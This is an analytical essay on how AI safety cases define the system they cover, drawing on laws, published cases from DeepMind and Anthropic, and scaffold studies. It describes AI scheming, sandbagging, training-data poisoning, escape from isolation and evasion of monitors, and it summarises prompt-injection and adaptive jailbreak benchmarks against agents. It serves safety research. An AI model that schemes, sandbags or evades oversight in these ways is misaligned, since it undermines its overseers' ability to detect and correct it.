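All of these texts give a model's developer duties concerning harms that may depend on somebody else's software. When they do, the developer lacks some of the relevant facts, and the customer who has them often has no corresponding duty. A developer can therefore comply in full and still produce an assessment that customers cannot cite as proof that their own products are safe.

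SB 53 narrows this gap for extreme harms. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be theft or assault if a human did it. The act excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. For example, an unsupervised agent might steal $2 billion using a customer's payment tool that the model's developer may never have heard of. The theft would require the tool, but the model would choose the transfers, so the act very probably covers the risk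 if it was foreseeable.

RobotCorp's hazard falls outside the definition. One death or a $10 million loss is far below the threshold, and an arm that moves too fast because of a wrong number in its code hardly fits any of the listed kinds of conduct. RobotCorp also isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't train Gemini. The result is the same under New York's definitions.

The same gap affects incident reporting. California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York will generally allow 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. A customer may well see the damage before the developer does, but neither act requires the customer to tell the developer. Both states do give the public a way to report incidents, which helps. New York's act also leaves a large developer free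 to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so a dispute over which part of the system failed may begin only after an accident.

The EU rules close more of the gap. They require the provider of a systemic-risk model to consider integration beforehand, and the Act has separate duties for those who provide or deploy AI systems. RobotCorp's robots could still be covered by neither. The strictest duties for systems apply to listed uses and to AI that serves as a safety component of certain products. A coding agent that writes an ordinary speed controller may fall outside both categories, because the robot contains the agent's code and not the agent. EU machinery law would still apply to the robot, but its manufacturer would have to connect the robot's safety to how an AI agent wrote its code.

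A safety case can cover more than the object the law names, and for a product it usually should. The author then needs to mark which claims concern the model in the legal sense, so that a regulator can find them and a customer doesn't mistake them for claims about the product. RobotCorp's practical difficulty is getting information about Gemini. The EU Act requires Google to document Gemini's capabilities and limitations for companies that build it into their AI systems. In California and New York, Google would have to publish Gemini's intended uses and restrictions if the model is above the threshold, but neither state's act requires it to answer RobotCorp's questions about robot code.

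## What published safety cases for frontier AI have put inside the boundary

The law gives RobotCorp few rights to information about Gemini, so its safety team would probably turn next to the safety arguments that developers and researchers have published. These range from templates about an imaginary system to a company's account of its own models. A reader can compare them by the object that the top-level claim names, what counts as part of that object, what the argument assumes about everything outside it, and which configuration was tested. The named object and the tested configuration often differ, and the early sketches describe no particular system that could be tested.

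### A template for cyberattacks and a sketch for scheming

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, published in November 2024 by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, covers offensive cyber capabilities. The object of the safety case is an "AI System", which the glossary defines as the hypothetical system under assessment. The template is for an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The developer can therefore leave safeguards such as filters and account checks outside the boundary.

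The argument starts from risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is someone like a data analyst, with technical skills but little knowledge of cybersecurity. This person has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find security holes in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI cannot raise them to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Evaluators test the claim with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver exploits a security flaw to find a hidden string of characters. If the results stay below the apprentice threshold, and the exercises are a fair proxy for real attacks, the claim holds for that risk model.

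Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, brings scaffolds and tools inside the boundary. At the most demanding standard, evaluators improve the prompts, add tools such as a browser, build agent scaffolds and fine-tune the model until further work brings little gain. The claim then covers every configuration the attacker could build, with the evaluators' best attempts serving as a proxy for the rest. The boundary therefore depends on the attacker. An analyst with $1,000 will probably use a commercial product with little modification, whereas a well-resourced state could fine-tune a model on a private collection of security flaws that the evaluators have never seen. The template uses a cautious threshold to allow for somewhat better scaffolds in the real world.

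All this covers known kinds of attack. Evaluators cannot write tests in advance for new kinds, so the template relies on monitoring the system and its use, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. These measures apply to a service that the developer runs, so the same top-level claim depends partly on what the weights can do, whoever runs them, and partly on the developer's control over its own service. If the developer published the weights, the inability argument might still hold, but nobody could take the model offline. The template lists weak monitoring of published models as a defeater, and it leaves open whether users get an API or the weights, which a real case would have to specify.

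Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketch arguments about scheming instead of misuse. They break down the risk over a system's life as follows:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A developer can argue that the system lacks the reasoning ability that scheming requires, that it could not do unacceptable harm even if nobody tried to stop it, or that control measures would prevent such harm. Evidence that the system is aligned can support any of these arguments, but Balesni and colleagues think the science is too immature for alignment to be a core argument. They don't require numerical estimates, because they expect current ones to be badly calibrated.

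Even without reliable numbers, the formula helps expose boundary errors, because the product only makes sense if all its factors describe the same configuration. As an invented example, suppose the bare model has a 5% chance of being able to scheme, and that long-term memory and access to company documents raise this to 40%. If the remaining factors are 10% and 2% in both cases, the risk is 1 in 10,000 for the bare model and 8 in 10,000 for the agent. A developer who tested the bare model but deployed the agent would underestimate the risk by a factor of eight.

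Balesni and colleagues' definition of scheming covers goals that a system picks up from its context during deployment, as well as goals it acquires in training. They expect the most worrying schemers to have consistent goals, probably encoded in the weights. Such goals would be present in every deployment, whereas a goal picked up from one company's documents would be limited to that company's deployment and easier to deal with.

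The environment in Balesni and colleagues' sketch is very large. Their scenarios include an AI that deliberately does badly in its safety tests, one that poisons its successor's training data while working for its developer, and one that persuades political leaders to act against human interests. Some of these harms can happen before any public release, so they want a comprehensive case to cover training, testing and use inside the developer's organisation. They also say that nobody has yet confidently met many of the assumptions their arguments need.

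### What the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case could not tell

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an inability argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is the ability to know one's own circumstances and use that knowledge. Google DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. The claim in the paper's diagram is about an "AI model X" in a "deployment Y".

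Stephen Barrett and five colleagues published a review of the case in April 2026. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified the intent of the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

The reviewers could not tell which system the safety case covered or where it would be deployed. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model with its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The paper did not specify which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, how many copies would run, or what would happen when the model changed. It was also unclear which decision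 the case was meant to support. Gemini's model card cited the case, but Google DeepMind's safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the paper may have been research that no deployment decision depended on.

To make progress, the reviewers drew their own model of the system, with eleven components in four layers:

- people who assign the work and people who review it or step in;
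- the scaffold, the software that assembles each prompt, and the memory;
- the language model;
- access rules, the gateway to tools, monitors, logs and incident response.

According to the review, Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. This seems slightly too strong, because the review also describes many of the tasks as work for an agent on a Linux computer with access to configuration files, so the tests must have included at least a simple scaffold. But a test scaffold is a poor substitute for an unspecified deployment with its own memory, permissions and monitors.

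The missing description mattered because Google DeepMind had to infer from Gemini's failure on these tasks that Gemini lacks this ability, and then infer that the deployed system lacks it too. The reviewers doubted both inferences, but the system boundary matters most for the second.

Gemini could fail all eleven situational awareness tasks and still be well informed about its situation once deployed. In nine of the tasks, the model had to realise that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. Most of the tests took place in a single session. In real use, a system prompt might supply facts that the model would otherwise have to work out, and a memory store could add more over weeks.

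The scaffold may similarly make up for a lack of stealth. The reviewers describe an agent that reads some files, calls a few services and changes a setting. Each step looks harmless, but together they give the agent a privileged position. A monitor that checks one step at a time might miss this even if the model is not especially good at concealment.

Some harms may require neither ability. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes the code and some settings, and a colleague approves the change because the summary is plausible and the automated checks pass. An ordinary shift in load then brings down Google's cloud service for hospitals, airlines and payment companies. RobotCorp has a similar worry about an agent that writes code for robots. The safety case must address this hazard if the deployment boundary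 includes the engineer and the permissions, but the hazard is easy to overlook if the boundary contains only the language model.

The reviewers also judged how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. For both stealth and awareness, they found moderate support for claims about what Gemini did in these tests and only weak support for claims about its abilities in deployment. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective, but invented numbers can illustrate how the support can disappear.

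Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails the tasks 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 20% of the time. Failure is then 4.75 times as likely if the model lacks awareness. Someone who began undecided should become about 83% confident that it does:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose that the deployed agent would be aware only because of its memory and system prompt, both of which the tests left out. The tested model might then fail 80% of the time even though the deployed agent was aware. The same person should end up only about 54% confident that the deployed agent lacks awareness:

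0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The test results are the same in both calculations, but they are much weaker evidence for a claim about the larger system. Repeating the tests would not help much, since they would still leave out the memory and the prompt.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* states that its counterarguments show only that the case did not justify its conclusion in the form stated. They do not prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsh on a research paper, but they praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and releasing its tests. They also objected that the case assumed effective human oversight and relied on product tests without checks on the organisation. These wider objections would remain even if the system description were complete.

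The reviewers suggest repairing the mismatch by either testing the agent as people will deploy it or narrowing the claim to what Google DeepMind tested. Narrowing the claim takes less work. Google DeepMind could claim that a stated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the test scaffolds and within a single session, does not reliably find and remove hidden constraints on its work.

The case also needed a clearer time limit. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers noted that developers want some of the abilities in question. An agent is more useful if it understands its surroundings or plans creatively. A boundary that includes future versions therefore includes versions that the developer is trying to improve in abilities that the case relies on the model lacking.

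### Anthropic's reports, from one model to the whole company

Anthropic has published several risk reports since October 2025, and what they cover has changed repeatedly. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run for obligations the company might later face under its own policy. It covers misalignment risk from the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judge that there is a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of these models' autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe.

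Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* relies largely on evidence from before 20 August, most of it about Claude Opus 4. The conclusions extend to Opus 4.1, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were already available when the report came out on 28 October 2025. Readers could therefore take "our deployed models" to include two models that the argument did not cover. Anthropic did give the August date, so a careful reader could avoid this mistake.

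In February 2026, Anthropic prepared a sabotage risk report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, assessing both the model's risks and the safeguards against them. In the same month, it issued a Risk Report covering the whole company. In April, it followed with a report on another single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Even when a report's title names only a model, an argument that relies on Anthropic's safeguards is about the model as Anthropic runs it.

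The company-wide report of August 2026 makes the most elaborate of these arguments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report was published on 14 August, and Anthropic now called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, up from very low in February. The misalignment argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2, as of 15 July. It addresses the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes serious harm more likely later.

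Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause harm, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code for a later model to use, escaping to outside computers, and undermining decisions in major governments. It then separates misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that someone engineers. For natural misalignment along these eight routes, Anthropic considers whether it has already seen the problem and whether the problem would appear across most inputs or only in particular contexts. For each kind, the supporting claims cover how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do, and whether Anthropic would stop it.

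Some of these claims are about the models. For example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely, partly because earlier models with similar training did not show it. Anthropic has also deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and their bad behaviour was not subtle. If this reasoning is sound, a customer can partly rely on it, because the effects of training remain in the weights wherever the model is deployed. The reasoning is less helpful for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, because a customer may use the model in a context that Anthropic never tested.

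Other claims are about Anthropic's monitoring. For internal use, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts to cause a harm that Anthropic could still reverse, many of them where Anthropic monitors. It argues that it would probably detect at least one attempt and then probably prevent the harm. This argument excludes widespread sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which Anthropic treats separately because it is hard to detect.

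The strength of this argument depends on where the model is running. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes ten independent attempts, half of them happen where someone is monitoring, and the monitors catch 30% of those. Each attempt has a 15% chance of detection, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80.

Give the same weights to a customer whose monitors cover only one attempt in twenty, and the chance becomes

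1 − 0.985^10 ≈ 0.14.

Most of the protection is gone even though the model is the same. If RobotCorp had built its coding agent on Claude, it could not have relied on the 80% figure. For external use, Anthropic makes the different and weaker argument that such use is likely to be lower in volume and more conservative. This is an assumption about the environment that customers can make false without telling Anthropic.

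Anthropic's central claim is harder to classify. It is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit their behaviour. Whether a model can do this depends on the oversight as well as the model's own abilities. A model that cannot fool Anthropic's monitors may easily fool a tired reviewer at a small company. The claim is therefore about both the model and a particular set of checks, and it could become false if either changed.

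Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic treats the lack of observed covert misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it, which is reasonable only if the models could not have hidden it. If they could have, the claims about their good behaviour would lose much of their support, and the argument from detection would presumably weaken too. Multiplying the probabilities that each argument fails, as if they were independent, would therefore be too optimistic.

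Anthropic can reasonably combine claims about models with claims about monitoring, because it controls both. But the overall rating of "low" does not show how much of the safety comes from each, so a reader who wants to reuse the argument has to separate them claim by claim. Claims about safeguards also need to list where those safeguards run, since The Next Web reports that some contractor chats had no bioweapon filters for months. Evidence from outside the company can arrive late. When Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at AISI.

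### Should a sketch be allowed to leave the boundary open?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries. Their main complaint is that these cases present a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. Aircraft engine engineers test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but they also argue from the decisions they made throughout the design. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety management always begins by scoping the system and its context and identifying hazards. An author who begins with capability tests may never do either.

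They also object to the notation in the cyber template. The claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack has evidence directly beneath it, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports the claim. This matters for the system boundary because the evidence consists of monitoring and emergency procedures, and the missing argument is where the author would have to say whose monitoring covers which deployment. Barrett's team found the same kind of gap in Google DeepMind's diagram, which had no argument linking test results to the claims about real-world ability they supported.

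Feakins and colleagues also object that some AI safety cases count only catastrophic harms, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal, which engineers already recognise as a hazard, becomes one only when the damage is that large, and who decides. Such a threshold would again exclude the robot accidents that worry RobotCorp.

The criticism is partly unfair to the early sketches. Balesni and colleagues call for cases that cover training, testing and internal use, although most of their evidence comes from evaluations. The cyber template is expressly about deployment decisions, but it notes that earlier decisions matter too. The York team's own example also shows that considering a system's whole life does not settle where its boundary lies. It organises safety measures by development, deployment and the period afterwards, which is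 an improvement, but its top goal is that a "Frontier AI System" does not lead to catastrophic impact, and that term could refer to weights, a service or an agent.

There is also a good reason to publish a sketch before anyone can fix the boundary. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers designed safety cases for deterministic systems with specifications, and that AI systems are fundamentally different. Evaluators partly discover what an AI system can do as they test it. If they had to fix every tool and use beforehand, they might exclude a configuration that turns out to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* makes the more modest defence that a complete case for a frontier model is not yet feasible, and it offers the template as a proof of concept that makes disagreements easier to locate.

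That defence works as long as the sketch marks what is missing and nobody uses it to approve a deployment. The cyber template mostly meets this condition, because it describes its system as hypothetical and says that a real case should specify the deployment. Google DeepMind's paper is harder to defend. It had results for a real model, and the model card cited it, yet X and Y were still placeholders in the top-level claim. If the paper was only research, saying so would have answered much of the criticism. Anyone who relied on it to deploy Gemini needed to specify X and Y first.

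The table compares the main documents. The entries for Google DeepMind's case follow Barrett's review.

| Document | Named object | Inside the boundary | What it assumes about the outside | Configuration tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety case template for frontier AI*, 2024 | A hypothetical "AI System" | The model with whatever prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning the attacker could use; for new kinds of attack, also the developer's monitoring and shutdown | Attackers have limited skill and money | None; a real case must supply one |
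| Balesni and colleagues, 2024 | An "AI system" throughout its life | The system's abilities and goals; control measures only if the argument relies on them | Varies: nobody intervenes, or the controls work | None; the developer must choose one |
| Google DeepMind's scheming case, 2025 | "AI model X" in "deployment Y" | Unclear: the language model alone, or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails | Oversight is at least as effective as it is for human staff | Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly by itself and in single sessions |
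| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Deployed models as of summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Later models need their own assessment | Mainly Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of 15 July 2026 | The models, plus Anthropic's monitoring and response | External use is lower in volume and more conservative | The models in Anthropic's alignment assessment, with evidence from earlier models |

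## Measure how scaffolds and tools change what a model does

Barrett's team doubted that tests of Gemini in a simple scaffold could support claims about a deployed agent with its own memory and permissions. Researchers can measure how much such a mismatch matters by keeping the weights fixed, changing the software around them and rerunning the same tests. Many did so in 2026, and most of them call the scaffold a "harness".

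A scaffold can change both what a model can do and how safely it uses its abilities. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability failures from safety failures. Failing to find the file with a robot's speed limit is a capability failure, while finding the file and deleting the limit on request is a safety failure. An agent that cannot find the file also leaves the limit in place, so it can look safe in a test. The paper's benchmark begins with harmless office work and later adds a request that would leave a file in an unsafe state. When GPT-5.3 ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, it made the unsafe change in only 3.8% of cases, but it also did less of the harmless work. Bisconti and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report competence at harmless tasks alongside any low rate of unsafe ones.

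### Effects on ability

Researchers have known for years that scaffolds and tools can make a model more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and estimated that most of them raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that GPT-4's score on a set of real software problems rose from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with an optimised one.

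The gap between scaffolds does not reliably close as models improve. Scores published in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) give some support to the idea that it does. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of software problems in one scaffold and 38.8% in another, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, Starace (2026) preregistered the prediction that the gap would close and tested it on a benchmark for general assistants in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, where it failed. The choice of scaffold changed one Claude Opus model's score by as much as 28 percentage points, and at the harder level the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds. Claude Opus scores also varied more on another software test. Gertler and colleagues report that on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Mobile, a benchmark for developing mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.5 scored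 2% with the scaffold OpenCode and 12% with Cursor, although the size of this gap is uncertain with so few tasks.

An inability argument about cyberattacks can depend on which scaffold the developer tests. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) cites an experiment on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9% when its scaffold also gave it a game-theoretic summary of the attack routes it had mapped. A developer who tested only the simpler scaffold would have measured less than half the success rate the model reached with the other.

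Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, traced a gain of this kind to the limit on how much text a model can read at once, its context window. A long programming job fills the window with old search results and test logs. Lewis ran the same weights in two versions of one scaffold. The plain version kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out, and told the model to change course when it repeated a failing command. With a window of 20,480 tokens (word fragments), the plain version solved 43 of 169 tasks and the other solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, their results were close. The better scaffold helped only when context space was scarce, so a test with a large window would have missed most of the effect.

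Agents can give different results even when nothing is changed, so a difference between two scaffolds may not be caused by the scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this by running seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and then repeating runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning without changes also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%. No scaffold consistently performed best.

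There were exceptions in both directions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B on a set of 445 tasks, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, probably because it does not ask the model to continue when a length limit cuts off its reply. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those two scaffolds, and neither result could have been predicted from the other.

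Scaffolds with similar scores can also differ greatly in cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found pass rates within 8 points of each other but a fortyfold gap in tokens per solved task. For a safety case that assumes an attacker with $1,000, as the cyber template does, cost may matter more than pass rate, because the attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper scaffold.

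A single tool can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access and fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. If RobotCorp tests its agent on public code with a browser switched on, it may measure how well the agent looks up answers, a skill that would be little help with RobotCorp's private code.

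### A controlled test of behaviour

David Gringras of Harvard University ran a large experiment on the other effect for *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He took six models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, and four safety benchmarks. These cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered largely the same items directly and through three scaffolds:

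- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, here with only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad;
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer and the first copy may revise it once;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

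Gringras registered his main hypotheses in advance, along with an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, below which he would treat a difference as negligible. After exclusions, he had 60,112 scored answers. Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. For ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference from direct answers lay within the margin. This is a stronger result than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because an experiment has too little data.

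Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, and missing answer options explain much of the drop. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split up a question, it usually left out the options. For each of the calls that answered sub-questions, at most 4% of inputs contained markers of those options, although the final call still had the full question. When Gringras put the options back for 200 items, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss. Llama 4 recovered none, so the missing options cannot explain the entire drop.

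Part of the 7.3 points may therefore reflect the format of the test rather than worse conduct. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points between the two, although the scoring method also differed. But a scaffold that loses answer options could lose other information too. Suppose RobotCorp's agent splits a job among sub-agents and gives one of them only the instruction "move the arm to the bin", leaving out the speed limit in the original request. The resulting code could be dangerous, even though the model would have respected the limit if it had seen it.

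### Why a small average does not excuse skipping a test

RobotCorp should still test an ordinary scaffold, even though ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold lowered safety by less than a point on average. That average covers six models and four kinds of behaviour, whereas RobotCorp will deploy one model and worry about one or two hazards.

Sycophancy under map-reduce is the clearest example. On the same questions, the scaffold lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4, a gap of 35.6 percentage points between the two changes. Pooled over the five models with usable data, the share rose by only 0.4 points, so the pooled figure is almost useless to somebody about to deploy Opus in that scaffold.

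The multi-agent scaffold's reassuring average also hid a drop in accuracy, from 84.9% to 67.9%, on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. Perhaps the critic's warnings about bias pushed models towards saying that the answer could not be determined. Only four of the twelve pairings of a scaffold with a benchmark passed the equivalence test, even before the results were split by model.

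Gringras also calculates that the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. Scaffold effects in opposite directions cancel out in the first figure, and the second is large partly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. Neither figure estimates how a particular scaffold will affect a particular model.

The experiment is limited as evidence about agents because its scaffolds were simple, its tools could not alter anything outside the conversation, and its benchmarks did not cover dangerous capabilities or scheming. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus reduces the loss under map-reduce to 5.6 points.

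### Agents under attack

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can do damage. Each of their 128 cases gives the agent a legitimate job and hides a hostile instruction in something the agent reads, such as a setup guide, a plugin's description or a stored note. The cases cover six phases of an agent's work, from configuration to recovery after an incident, and run in sandboxes with simulated payments, messages and other services. Four models ran in all three scaffolds (OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot) and two more ran only in OpenClaw, making 14 configurations. Each configuration attempted every case three times.

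The hostile instruction succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, depending on the configuration. With GLM-5.2, it succeeded in 54.7% of runs on OpenClaw, 23.8% on Hermes and 12.6% on Nanobot. GLM-5.2 completed the legitimate job at nearly the same rate on OpenClaw and Nanobot (95.3% and 92.9%), so incompetence does not explain why the instruction succeeded less often on Nanobot. The safest model was GLM-5.2 on Nanobot and MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw and Hermes, so a company could choose the wrong model if it relied on results from a different scaffold.

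On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 often identified a security risk but the attack still succeeded. It identified a risk in 92.2% of runs and the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so both must have happened in at least 46.9% of runs (92.2 + 54.7 − 100). A safety case that relied on the model to recognise attacks would need a further argument that something in the scaffold then blocks the action.

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) compared scaffolds with the bare model, which *HarnessRisk* does not do. They put four GPT models into five scaffolds for scientific work and made 50 requests for chemical modifications that would make a compound more harmful. For requests with no trick in the wording, they sampled three answers each and counted the model as complying if any of the three was harmful. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of these requests on its own, 20% in the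 scaffold ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent.

The effect varied by model and scaffold. In ten of the twenty pairings of a model with a scaffold, compliance with plain requests stayed level or fell, and GPT-6-Luna's compliance did not rise in any of the five scaffolds. The scaffold CACTUS changed compliance with plain requests by only −2 to +4 points. Lee and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which a program rewords each request in response to the model's previous answers. The attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 2% for the bare model to 60% in CACTUS, while its success rate against GPT-5.2 fell by 20 points. An evaluator who tested CACTUS only with plain requests, or only with GPT-5.2, would have missed the increase.

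With only fifty requests, each one is worth 2 percentage points, so changes of 2 or 4 points mean little. Lee and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack only once and used GPT-5.5 to judge all the answers, including its own. These limitations are unlikely to explain the rise from 2% to 60%.

### Where the studies disagree

All three studies support testing the configuration that people will use, but they differ on what to expect from an ordinary, untested scaffold. Gringras found that scaffolds which pass on the full question barely change safety on average. Lee and colleagues conclude that a scaffold does not reliably preserve the model's safety. In *HarnessRisk*, even the averages differed widely, with mean attack success of about 55% on OpenClaw, 42% on Hermes and 33% on Nanobot for the four models that ran in every scaffold.

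The tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Gringras asked questions with a safe answer, and his scaffolds could do little more than have the model think longer or look again. The agents in *HarnessRisk* could install plugins, send messages and change settings, and they faced attempts to misdirect them. Attacks can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues saw large increases with plain requests. However, their agents had instructions and tools designed for chemistry. For a coding agent with write access, such as RobotCorp's, the results from *HarnessRisk* and the chemistry study seem the better guide. Gringras's averages are more relevant to a chat service that adds a reasoning step.

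A scaffold can also make a model much safer. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after a July 2026 incident in which its models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised outside systems. In some comparisons, the models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside the task was more than 100 times lower with a production scaffold and system prompt than in the research setup.

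### Describe the scaffold by its components

To test a configuration or notice that it has changed, people need a more detailed description than the name of its design. Gringras compared his own map-reduce scaffold with one from the software framework LangChain, using the same model and 50 bias questions. His version lowered accuracy by 28 points, while LangChain's lowered it by 4. LangChain's version also includes the original question in the separate calls.

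Gertler and colleagues propose a standard description with eight components. They kept a component only if it recurs across systems, can fail independently of the others, and could plausibly affect ability, safety, cost or how easily people can audit the agent. The last two columns of the table are invented for RobotCorp.

| Component | What it controls | In RobotCorp's agent | What to check first after a change |
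|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides a job, orders the steps and stops | Up to three sub-agents per job | Whether safety limits reach every sub-agent |
| Context and memory | What the model sees on each call and keeps between sessions | Shortens old test logs; keeps project notes | Whether limits stay in view during long jobs |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how output becomes action | File editor, test runner, robot simulator | Jobs in which the new tool could do harm |
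| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | RobotCorp's coding rules | Jobs that put the rules under pressure |
| Sandboxing | Enforced limits on files, networks and processes | No connection to robots in service | Attempts to reach forbidden systems |
| Permission model | What the agent may do alone, with approval or never | May propose a change but not release it | Forbidden actions, with and without approval |
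| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on output and records of behaviour | Speed tests on every change; full logs | Planted defects |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Retries, time limits and saved progress | Stops after four hours | Unfinished and cut-off jobs |

Sandboxing and permissions fail in different ways. An agent in a sound sandbox can still delete the project it is working on if nobody required approval for deletions. An approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. If a supplier describes both as one "security layer", the customer cannot tell which of these failures the product guards against.

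The description also has to name the exact model version, since the scaffold's effects depend on the model. It should record the test environment separately. Bisconti and colleagues represent an agentic system as (M, H, E), for model, harness and environment, and the code that RobotCorp's agent edits belongs to E. An agent that behaved well in a tidy test project could still misbehave in an old project full of misleading comments.

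Gertler and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from coding agents and regard the fit to other kinds of work as a hypothesis. This is not a problem for RobotCorp, but a safety case for a medical agent, for example, will probably need additional fields.

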